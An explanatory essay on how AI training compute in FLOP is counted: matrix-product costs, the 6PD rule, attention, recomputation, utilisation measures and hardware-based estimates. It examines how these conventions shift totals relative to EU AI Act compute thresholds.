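# Counting floating-point operations in AI training: why totals differ and what that means for compute thresholds

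## FLOP, kernels and compute thresholds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point form. Researchers call the total number of these operations used to train an AI model its training compute, and use it as a rough measure of how much work went into the model. Lawmakers also use it to decide which models to regulate more strictly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties.

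Floating-point form is a version of scientific notation that computers use to store numbers. The computer keeps a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (in practice, binary digits) and an exponent, so 6.25 × 10^-6 and 6.25 × 10^7 take up the same space in memory. The form is called "floating-point" because the exponent sets the position of the point. The computer rounds numbers that need more digits than are available.

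### Amount and speed

FLOP measa quantity of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Real training falls well short of the top speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Large runs usually reach 30 to 50% of the peak, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

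A number of operations and a speed in operations per second are easy to confuse in writing, since "FLOPs" can mean the first and "FLOPS" the second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's client note, describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". A threshold on speed would apply to computer centres. Heim and Koessler note that the United States' Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had a reporting rule for clusters above a certain capacity per second, separate from its rule for training runs.

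Some papers report training compute in petaflop-days (PF-days), a unit of amount that can be mistaken for a unit of speed. One PF-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports its training compute in PF-days, calculated from a formula rather than from measured running time.

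### Why a matrix product costs 2mnk

Matrix multiplication accounts for almost all the FLOP in training, as Simon Boehm's *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* observes. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Take two small ones:

```
A = | 1  2  3 |      B = |  7   8 |
    | 4  5  6 |          |  9  10 |
                         | 11  12 |
```

The top-left entry of the product AB combines the first row of A with the first column of B: 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 58. That takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. The product has four entries, so computing all of them takes 20 FLOP.

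The product of an m by k matrix and a k by n matrix has mn entries, each of which needs k multiplications and k − 1 additions, so the exact count is mn(2k − 1). Engineers nearly always write 2mnk, which pairs every multiplication with an addition. In the example, where k = 3, this gives 24, which is 20% too high. The matrices in a language model are thousands of numbers wide, and at k = 4,096 the excess is about 0.012%.

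The shortcut, 2mnk, is exact when a matrix product is added to an existing matrix. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* defines the standard library routine, GEMM (general matrix multiplication), as a product that is scaled and added to a matrix already in memory. Leaving the scaling aside, this addition raises the count for each entry from 2k − 1 to 2k. A University of Texas at Austin course page, *matrix matrix operations*, arrives at 2mnk this way for AB + C.

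### From matrix products to C = 6PD

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the network's parameters, and most of these sit in weight matrices. Suppose that one such matrix, W, has k rows and n columns, and therefore kn parameters, and that T tokens arrive together as a T by k matrix X. The cost of training W on those tokens comes from three products:

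- In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip calculates XW. By the rule above this costs 2Tkn FLOP, or 2 per parameter and token.
- The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error. It starts from G, a T by n matrix that describes how the error changes with the layer's output. Multiplying X, turned on its side, by G gives the correction for the weights, for another 2Tkn.
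- Multiplying G by W, also turned on its side, gives the same information about the layer's input, which the layer before needs for its own corrections. This costs 2Tkn again.

The sum is 6Tkn: 2 FLOP per parameter and token forward, 4 backward. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open language model for code, derives the factor along the same lines. Adding up all the weight matrices and all the training tokens gives

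C = 6PD,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, P has to be the number in use.) The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who needed a simple measure of compute to study how a model's performance depends on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

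6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A training run of about 870 petaFLOP/s-days, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would take 400 A100s a week at peak speed, or about 1,000 A100s a week at 40% of peak. The total is the same in both cases, and it is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### What the rule leaves out

Kaplan and colleagues dropped several terms on purpose. Some are tiny, such as the activation functions that a network applies to individual numbers between matrix products. The parameter update is also small, because it takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter only once per training step. Processing each token takes 6 FLOP per parameter, and a step in their experiments typically covered 524,288 tokens.

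Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the tokens before it, involves two matrix products that contain no parameters. The FLOP they require per token grow with the length of the text, which the parameter count P does not reflect. For a model with L layers, width d (how many numbers represent one token) and sequences of S tokens, Kaplan and colleagues put this at 2LSd FLOP per token in the forward pass. The weight matrices of their standard transformer hold 12Ld² parameters and so require 24Ld² FLOP per token. The ratio of attention FLOP to weight-matrix FLOP is therefore S/(12d). With their sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, these products add about 5%. With a width of 8,192 and sequences of 131,072 tokens, they would add 133%, and 6PD would miss more than half of the total FLOP.

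The rule therefore holds only when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the sequence length. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines seems to misstate this condition, comparing a twelfth of the sequence length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with sequences of several hundred million tokens, so the condition as written rules out practically nothing.

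The total also depends on which parameters P includes. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Looking one up takes almost no computation, and Epoch AI counts it as zero. At the end of the network, a matrix of the same size turns the final result into a score for every possible next token, which requires a full matrix product. Kaplan and colleagues left both out. This hardly matters for their model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, where the embeddings have about 5% as many parameters as the rest of the model. But their model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million parameters in its embeddings and only about 390,000 elsewhere. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns, drawing on earlier work, that ignoring the embeddings can bias estimates for small models. The effect is slight for the very large models that legal compute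 thresholds are meant to cover.

### From a line of code to the chip

This arithmetic usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a GPU as a highly parallel processor, which means it has many processing elements that work at the same time. Matrix products suit GPUs well because no entry of the result depends on any other.

The ordinary cores of a GPU add or multiply individual numbers, or do both in one operation, called a fused multiply-add. Since the Volta generation of 2017, as *mulling over matrix multiplications in cuda* (2025) explains, NVIDIA's chips have also contained tensor cores, which multiply whole small matrices. "Tensor core" is NVIDIA's name, but people now use it loosely for any matrix unit. The software company Modular puts the early blocks at around 16 × 16 × 16, which is 8,192 FLOP by the 2mnk rule. NVIDIA's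 Blackwell generation handles blocks of up to 256 × 256 × 16, or about 2.1 million FLOP.

How fast a matrix unit runs depends on the number format, which is how the chip stores each number. BF16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four. INT8 stores whole numbers without an exponent, so INT8 arithmetic is not floating-point. Shorter numbers take less time to move, and the circuits can process more of them at once. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, a set of benchmarks, found about 7.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 13.5 trillion in INT8 on the same matrix hardware. A chip therefore has several top speeds, depending on the format, and any estimate based on chip-hours has to use the speed for the format used in the training run.

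A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU and performs one step of a computation. Researchers seldom write kernels themselves. They write model code in a framework such as PyTorch, where one layer might look like this:

```
y = gelu(x @ W + b)
```

The line multiplies the input x by the weights W, adds a list of numbers b and applies a curve called GELU to each result. When it runs on an NVIDIA chip, PyTorch checks the shapes and formats of x and W and typically passes the product to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which selects a suitable ready-made kernel. That kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of processing elements. Each group loads the matching strips of x and W, feeds them to the tensor cores piece by piece and adds up the partial results. Separate kernels then add b and apply the curve, unless a compiler has merged these steps into one fused kernel.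 PyTorch also derives the two products of the backward pass, which aren't written in the researcher's code, and launches kernels for them.

Good kernels are hard to write. A plain matrix product takes ten lines of code, while ATLAS, an optimised library, has more than 130,000, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Numerical Methods* (2019). The slides also show that one program can run ten times faster than another that performs the same number of operations, so running time alone is a poor guide to FLOP.

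### Why laws use training compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a developer can estimate it early. Developers plan the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so they can calculate 6PD before training starts, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. The estimate is also easy to calculate and loosely tracks capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The EU's 10^25 threshold remains in force, and according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), this year's amendment of the AI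 Act did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The American executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### One training run, several totals

A compute threshold assumes that a training run has a single FLOP count. The guidelines do not describe the shape of the 3.8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, so this example assumes 32 layers, a width of 3,072, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and sequences of 4,096 tokens, which give the right number of parameters. Published counting conventions give quite different totals for training this model on the same 3.3 trillion tokens.

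| What goes into the count | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices in the layers only, as in Kaplan and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| The same plus the output matrix | 7.4 × 10^22 |
| Every stored parameter, as in the European Commission's formula | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| Layers, output matrix and attention to earlier tokens only | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| Layers, output matrix and attention between all pairs of tokens | 9.0 × 10^22 |

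None of these is a mistake. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines model size as in the second row, including the output matrix and excluding the embeddings. The two attention rows differ because tokens in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so half of the token pairs don't affect the result. *CWM* halves the operation count for attention for that reason. The attention term in the formula from *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, is twice as large, as it would be without the halving. For models that handle images as well as text, *ScAn-Bench* instead uses the total from PyTorch's built-in operation counter.

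The gap between the lowest and highest rows is 25%, even before considering what the chips actually did. Outsiders who estimate FLOP from chip-hours face a wider gap. Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, assuming the chips ran at 30% of their top speed; at 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Better records would show how fast the chips ran, but anyone counting FLOP would still have to decide whether to include the half of attention that has no effect on the result.

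Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting training FLOP, but they consider the exact details "not critical" while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for following trends or for distinguishing a frontier model from a student project. The details matter more when a developer faces a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and its run comes to 9 × 10^24 by one formula and 1.1 × 10^25 by another.

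## Theoretical, executed and useful operations

The totals in the table above come from formulas that anyone can apply before a chip has done any work. What the chips then do differs again: GPUs repeat some calculations, fill awkward array shapes with zeros and now and then lose hours of work in a crash. The number of FLOP in a training run can therefore mean any of the following:

- Theoretical operations are the number that a formula gives from the model's architecture and the sizes of its arrays. 6PD is such a formula.
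- Executed operations are all the arithmetic that the hardware carried out, including repeated and wasted work.
- Useful operations are the arithmetic that the mathematics of training requires, without recomputation, padding or multiplication by known zeros.

This example uses a single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million parameters, and a batch with room for 1,000 tokens. Text fills 900 of those places, and the other 100 hold padding, which brings short texts up to a common length. The GPU processes the batch in tiles of 128 rows, so it computes 1,024 rows, the last 24 of them empty. To save memory, the engineers run the forward pass twice, a technique explained below.

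| Count | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 × 16.8 million × 900 | 9.1 × 10^10 |
| Theoretical, from the size of the array | 6 × 16.8 million × 1,000 | 1.01 × 10^11 |
| Executed | 8 × 16.8 million × 1,024 | 1.37 × 10^11 |

The chip does about half as much arithmetic again as the training needs.

The theoretical count lies between the other two here, but it doesn't have to. Someone who puts 900 tokens into the formula instead of 1,000 gets the useful count exactly. A formula can also give less than the useful count if it omits some of the useful work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 6 FLOP per active parameter per token for a language model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token. This omits the attention products, which made up about 2% of the total in pretraining, the long first phase of training. Conversely, a formula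 that includes attention between all pairs of tokens can give more than the executed count if the kernel skips the pairs that have no effect.

Crashes also raise the executed count above the useful one. A large run saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals. After a crash, it returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps completed since then. The chips execute those steps twice, but only the second attempt shapes the final model, and the D in 6PD includes the tokens once. Beam's pretraining recovered this way 103 times in 21.9 days.

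### Activation recomputation

Running the forward pass twice saves memory. As the derivation of 6PD showed, the correction for a weight matrix depends on the layer's input, X. The forward pass computes X, but the backward pass doesn't use it until later, and the delay is longest for the first layer. Without the second forward pass, the GPU has to store each layer's X and other intermediate results, known as activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer.

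Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how much memory this takes. In a standard transformer with 16-bit numbers, one layer needs about

bSd(34 + 5aS/d) bytes,

where b is the number of sequences processed together, S the tokens in each, d the width of the model and a the number of attention heads (the parallel attention calculations in a layer). GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 heads, 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The bracket then comes to 114, and a single sequence takes up 2.9 gigabytes per layer, or 275 gigabytes in all. An A100 has at most 80. Developers spread the load over many GPUs, but that often isn't enough.

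Full activation recomputation, also known as gradient checkpointing, trades arithmetic for memory:

1. During the forward pass, the GPU keeps only the input to each layer and discards the other activations.
2. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the GPU fetches the stored input and runs that layer forward again, which restores the missing activations.
3. It calculates the corrections for the layer's weights and input, frees the memory and moves on to the layer before.

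By the end, every layer has run forward twice. Training takes 2 FLOP per parameter and token for the first forward pass, 2 for the second and 4 for the backward pass, so the total rises from 6PD to about 8PD. In the GPT-3 example, the activations kept in memory shrink from 275 gigabytes to about 5. The trained model doesn't change, because the second forward pass only recomputes values from the first.

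Full recomputation adds a third to the operation count, which can move a model across a threshold. Model A, a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6PD rule. With full recomputation, its chips would have executed 1.003 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative line above which a model that generates language counts as general-purpose AI, so Model A would be just above the line if the recomputed operations were included and a quarter below it if they were not.

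Few developers now need to recompute everything. Korthikanti and colleagues noticed that a few steps inside attention take up much of the memory but require little arithmetic. Recomputing only those steps would save 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3 while adding 2.7% more FLOP. For MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, the figures are 65% and 1.6%. *MeCeFO* (2025), a method for keeping a run going when machines fail, applies recomputation to the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that comes after attention. When one machine takes over the work of a failed one, it stores only the inputs to these blocks and recomputes the rest. This adds about a third to the operations in those blocks, so the number of operations executed on a token can depend on whether a machine in the cluster has failed.

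The multiplier can therefore be anywhere from 6 to 8, and it can change during training. Beam's developers used no recomputation in pretraining and full recomputation in the later reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error on tasks) on long texts.

Running time is an unreliable measure of the multiplier. On one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 19.6 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes without recomputation and 27.2 with it. Recomputation added 39% to the time but 33% to the arithmetic. They attributed the difference to an optimisation that speeds up the ordinary backward pass by overlapping communication with calculation.

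### Two measures of utilisation

Engineers describe how well a run uses its chips by dividing the speed it achieves by the chips' peak rate. Google's researchers needed two versions of this ratio for their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, because recomputation keeps chips busy without moving training forward:

```
MFU = theoretical FLOP per second / peak FLOP/s of all chips
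HFU = the same, with recomputed FLOP added to the numerator
```

The numerator of model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) covers one forward and one backward pass, "regardless of implementation or hardware limitations", according to *Performance metrics*, documentation for the open-source training library MaxText. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, recommends MFU for comparing training runs and hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) for checking whether the kernels keep the hardware busy.

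Google published both figures for the same PaLM training run on 6,144 of its TPU v4 AI chips. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, which announced the model, reports an HFU of 57.8%, and Google's *tpu v4 benchmarking* reports an MFU of 46%. The ratio is about 1.26, which means the chips executed roughly 7.5 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, or repeated about three quarters of the forward computation. The source code of Oumi, another open-source training library, uses almost the same share. In a comment there, a programmer notes that the PaLM paper mentions 75% but that its figures only work out with 73%, and wonders whether the paper contains an error.

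As that comment suggests, HFU usually comes from a formula too. Korthikanti and colleagues define hardware FLOP as the operations the hardware performs, but they calculate them with a lower-bound formula that adds recomputed operations to the model's own. The formula omits padding and training steps lost in a crash. An HFU figure is therefore closer to the executed count than an MFU figure is, but it can still be too low.

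Training can also be slow when HFU is high. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s and reached an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with their own method. Counting the recomputed operations too gives an HFU of about 56% in the first case and 55% in the second. The chips executed operations at about the same rate in both cases, but the second setup processed the training data 29% faster.

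Published MFU figures vary widely, and the newest is not the highest. In this table, the figures for the first four runs come from Google, and those for Beam come from its technical report.

| Training run | MFU |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, on V100 GPUs | 21% |
| Megatron–Turing NLG (MT-NLG), on 2,240 A100 GPUs | 30% |
| Gopher, on 4,096 TPU v3 chips | 32% |
| PaLM, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| Beam pretraining, on 6,144 GB300 GPUs, steady running | 21% |
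| Beam pretraining, average including slow restarts | 18% |
| Beam, later phase with texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 13.7% |
| Beam, later phase with texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 7.7% |

Besides waiting for data, GPUs can wait for one another, which also keeps runs below the peak. When developers split a model's layers into consecutive stages on different GPUs, the later stages are idle at the start of each training step, until the first results reach them, and at the end, after they finish their share of the backward pass. The earlier stages are idle in the middle, between their forward and backward work. With p stages and m portions of data per step, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* gives the idle share of time as about (p − 1)/(p + m − 1), or 18% for 8 stages and 32 portions.

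Some of the variation comes from how people calculate MFU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the PaLM formula as 6P + 12LSd FLOP per token, where L is the number of layers. The second term covers attention between all pairs of tokens and is twice what Kaplan and colleagues allowed. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model with the dimensions assumed earlier, the same run would have an MFU of 40% by the 6P rule and 48% by the PaLM formula. Beam's developers leave attention out, which makes little difference in pretraining. But attention grows with the length of the text, so part of the drop to 7.7% probably reflects work that the GPUs did but the formula omits.

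Measurements of time can also differ. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU from recordings of a run's activity. For GPUs, it estimates the FLOP from the model's parameters and dimensions. For TPUs, it adds up the FLOP that Google's compiler recorded and divides the total by the time those operations were active. This excludes idle time between operations, which raises the MFU reported for TPUs.

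### From chip-hours to FLOP

These ratios matter for regulation because one of the two standard ways of estimating training compute depends on them. Where 6PD starts from the model, the hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the length of training in seconds (not the number of layers, as above), H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilisation. The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose either method.

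Beam is a good test because its technical report has figures for both. It used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and its developers put the peak rate of each at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, the format they mainly used. At that rate throughout, the cluster would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by the steady-state MFU of 21% gives 5.5 × 10^24. The parameter formula, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, gives only 3.3 × 10^24.

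Most of the gap disappears once U covers the whole period. After a typical restart, Beam's GPUs took about half an hour to return to 90% of their normal speed, which lowers the average MFU to 18% and the estimate to 4.7 × 10^24. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went on detecting failures, reloading checkpoints, repeating lost steps and lending the cluster out for other purposes. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers the estimate to 3.6 × 10^24, about 9% above the formula's result. The executed total is between 3.6 and 4.7 × 10^24, depending on how much of the lost time the GPUs spent calculating.

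Few outsiders have this much information, and even developers can pick the wrong U. The guidelines define it as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" during the period of use, which an engineer could read as MFU, HFU or the number that a monitoring tool displays under that name. In NVIDIA's standard tool, nvidia-smi, GPU utilisation is the share of time during which at least one kernel was running. A GPU therefore counts as fully busy even when its kernel is waiting for data from memory or uses only a small part of the chip. The tool can display 95% on a run with an MFU of 40%.

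An example in the guidelines shows how much the choice between MFU and HFU matters. Model H, a language model with a billion parameters, took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s, which each have a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At full speed, that would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation. If this is the MFU and the developer used full recomputation, the HFU would be 67%.

| Meaning of U | Value | Estimate for Model H |
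|---|---|---|
| MFU | 50% | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| HFU with full recomputation | 67% | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Share of time busy, from a monitoring tool | 95% | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |

(The first appears as 6.5 × 10^23 in the guidelines.) Only MFU is consistent with the rest of the document, because the Commission tells developers they need not count recomputation, and using HFU would include it. This conclusion does not appear in the annex that contains the formula.

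The choice of estimate does not change which thresholds Model H crosses, since all three estimates lie between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. It would matter for Beam's pretraining, where the Commission's 50% gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, while the parameter formula gives a quarter of that, below the threshold. Neither figure includes the reinforcement learning that followed, which occupied about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than twice the GPU time of pretraining.

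The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024) suggests an even simpler hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by the peak rate without a utilisation factor. This works well as a first screen, because a run that would stay below a threshold even at 100% utilisation is certainly below it. As an estimate, it would overstate Beam's pretraining compute eightfold. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, considers the formula method more precise and often preferable.

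### How far apart the two methods can lie

The guidelines do not give the number of training tokens for Model H, so its 6PD total is unknown. But the hardware estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 looks very high for a model with a billion parameters. For 6PD to give the same total, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens. The most that any other language model in the annex used is 36 trillion. With 10 trillion, about as many as Model G, the formula would give 6 × 10^22, which is about one-eleventh of the hardware estimate and below the 10^23 line.

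If the gap is close to that large, it could have several causes. The assumed 50% may be far too high. An MFU of about 5% would close an elevenfold gap on its own. Beam's long-text phase had a single-digit MFU, though a short-text run at that level would be badly inefficient. Recomputation accounts for at most a third. The GPU hours may also include restarts, abandoned attempts or later phases of training that the token count leaves out.

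Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher runs on the same GPUs, each token takes 2 FLOP for every parameter of the teacher on top of 6 for every parameter of the student. A teacher with 27 billion parameters would raise the total for a one-billion-parameter student tenfold. The estimate from GPU hours would then be right, and 6PD, applied to the student alone, would miss nine tenths of the computation. A large gap between the methods may therefore mean that they cover different work, and it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

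In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared both methods on 23 estimates for models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. The two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues don't say which method tends to give the higher number.

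They conclude that the methods produce similar estimates, and cite earlier work in which the two never differed by more than a factor of two. The standard deviation suggests weaker agreement, since a ratio of two is less than one standard deviation above the average. They also report a close statistical fit between the two sets of estimates (an R² of 0.897), but this is weak evidence because the models in Epoch AI's database range over many orders of magnitude. Across such a wide range, two sets of estimates can fit closely even if they differ by a factor of two for every model.

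Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. The main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), while the annex with the practical guidance recommends the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two averages are almost the same. For Model H with 10 trillion tokens, the geometric mean would be 2.0 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean 1.1 × 10^23. Neither is a good answer in that case, because averaging helps when two methods measure the same thing with independent errors. If one estimate includes a teacher model and the other doesn't, the average doesn't correspond to any computation that took place. Erben and colleagues also suggest treating a large difference as a sign that something is missing from one of the estimates and looking for it, which is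 a better use of the pair.

Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware-based method for regulation if they had to choose one. It works for any training technique, and a cloud provider can confirm the number of chips and hours without learning how the model works. Its weakness is that chip-hours can't be split by purpose afterwards. GPU logs don't separate two jobs that share a chip, and a regulator who wants to exclude some kind of work needs the developer's help to identify it.

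### Should recomputation count?

Recomputation is the clearest case of work that chips perform but training does not mathematically require. The GPU repeats earlier calculations instead of keeping their results in memory, which saves memory but adds nothing to what the model can do. The main proposals disagree about how to treat this work. The Frontier Model Forum would leave it out because it does not improve the model, and the European Commission also lists it among the work that developers need not include.

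In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to the Forum's exclusions, which include recomputation. They point out that the Forum represents the companies that would have to do the counting, and they argue that the exclusions would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of regulators' sight. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a model, whether or not the final model needed it in theory. They argue that a narrow definition gives developers a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt, and give multiplications by zero, teacher models and discarded versions of a model as examples. They don't argue separately for counting recomputation.

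The general argument is much stronger for teacher models than for recomputation. Moving work from the student to a teacher gives a developer a more capable model for the same declared total, while recomputing activations produces exactly the same model as storing them. If the repeated work counted, then of two companies training identical models on identical data, the one with less memory per chip would cross a threshold first.

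Recomputation may add capability indirectly, by letting a developer train a model that would not otherwise fit on the available chips. Korthikanti and colleagues say that none of their test models, which had 22 billion parameters or more, would have fitted into memory without their memory-saving techniques. But 6PD already reflects a larger model's size through P, so adding the recomputation would count the model once for its size and again for the means of fitting it into memory.

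Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about checking the numbers. A developer's hardware records might show 1.2 × 10^25 executed FLOP. If the run used full recomputation, a quarter of that was repeated work, and the developer can properly report 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. If the run repeated only the attention steps that need little compute, adding about 2%, the correct figure is 1.18 × 10^25. The number of chips, the hours and the power bill would look the same in both cases. A regulator would need to see the training configuration to distinguish them, and also the kernel code for some fused attention kernels, which recompute intermediate results by design.

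Casper and colleagues also call for itemised reports that an auditor can check, which would deal with most of the problem without counting the repeated work. A developer would state the executed total, the amount deducted for recomputation, and which layers and training phases the deduction covers. For Beam, the deduction would be zero for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning it could reach a quarter of the operations executed in updating the model.

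## What counts as one operation

Itemised reports only help if everyone counts the items in the same unit. The unit is clear enough for additions and multiplications, but a GPU also divides, compares, converts and copies numbers during training, and researchers count those steps differently.

### Zero, one or several

How a fused multiply-add is counted affects a language model's total far more than any other choice about elementary operations. Engineers normally count it as two FLOP, and chip makers do the same when they state a peak rate. Some papers count it once and still call the result FLOPs, which halves the total. A training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP then comes to 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

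A division or an exponential is one mathematical operation, but a chip usually needs several instructions to compute it. GPUs typically divide by estimating the reciprocal of the divisor and improving the estimate with a few multiply-adds. For an exponential, they bring the input into a convenient range and then use a special circuit or a polynomial. Each division or exponential therefore counts as one FLOP if you count mathematical functions, but as several if you count instructions. The number of instructions depends on the chip and on the accuracy the program needs.

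Comparisons, type conversions and copies take GPU time but don't add or multiply anything. A comparison finds the larger of two numbers. A conversion from 32 bits to 8 rounds a number and can change its value, while a copy leaves the value unchanged. Most people count all three as zero operations.

Researchers who compare models by FLOP settle these cases differently. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) compares small models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (Kladny, Mordig and colleagues, 2026) studies language models in which each token passes through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve a small language model, for instance by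 reducing its FLOP per token.

| Operation | Hoover and colleagues | Kladny and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add in a matrix product | 2 | 2 | included |
| Addition, multiplication or division of single numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SiLU, an activation function | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GELU, another activation function | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Choosing the k largest of n numbers | 0 | n log₂(k + 1) | 0 |
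| Type conversion | 0 | not listed | 0 |
| Copying an element to or from a chosen position | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Hoover and colleagues don't list SiLU and GELU, so the table adds up their parts.)

Even a detailed set of rules can give two totals for the same result. Hoover and colleagues count multiplying by a mask, an array of zeros and ones that removes unwanted entries, as one FLOP per entry, but count selecting the wanted entries as zero. A programmer can therefore lower the total by rewriting one line, without changing the output. Kladny and colleagues count the sum of n numbers as 2n FLOP, although it takes only n − 1 additions. They say they want consistency between the methods they compare rather than an exact count of hardware instructions, and the choice is harmless for that purpose.

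### How much it matters for a transformer

For a large transformer, these differences barely affect the total. The example model with 3.8 billion parameters has a width of 3,072 and sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table below shows the operations for one token in one of its layers during the forward pass, assuming 32 attention heads and the values from Kladny and colleagues. Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, and the skip additions add the input of each half of the layer to that half's output.

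| Step | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices | 226 million | 101 ns |
| Attention products, all pairs of tokens | 50 million | 22 ns |
| Softmax | 0.26 million | 66 ns |
| GELU | 0.07 million | 6 ns |
| Two normalisations and two skip additions | 0.05 million | 8 ns |

The last three rows make up 0.14% of the FLOP. Counting each exponential as 10 FLOP and each GELU as 20 would raise their share to only 0.6%. The share is small because a matrix product uses each number in thousands of multiply-adds, while the other steps use each number only a few times. Longer texts don't change the share much, because the work in softmax and in the attention products grows at the same rate.

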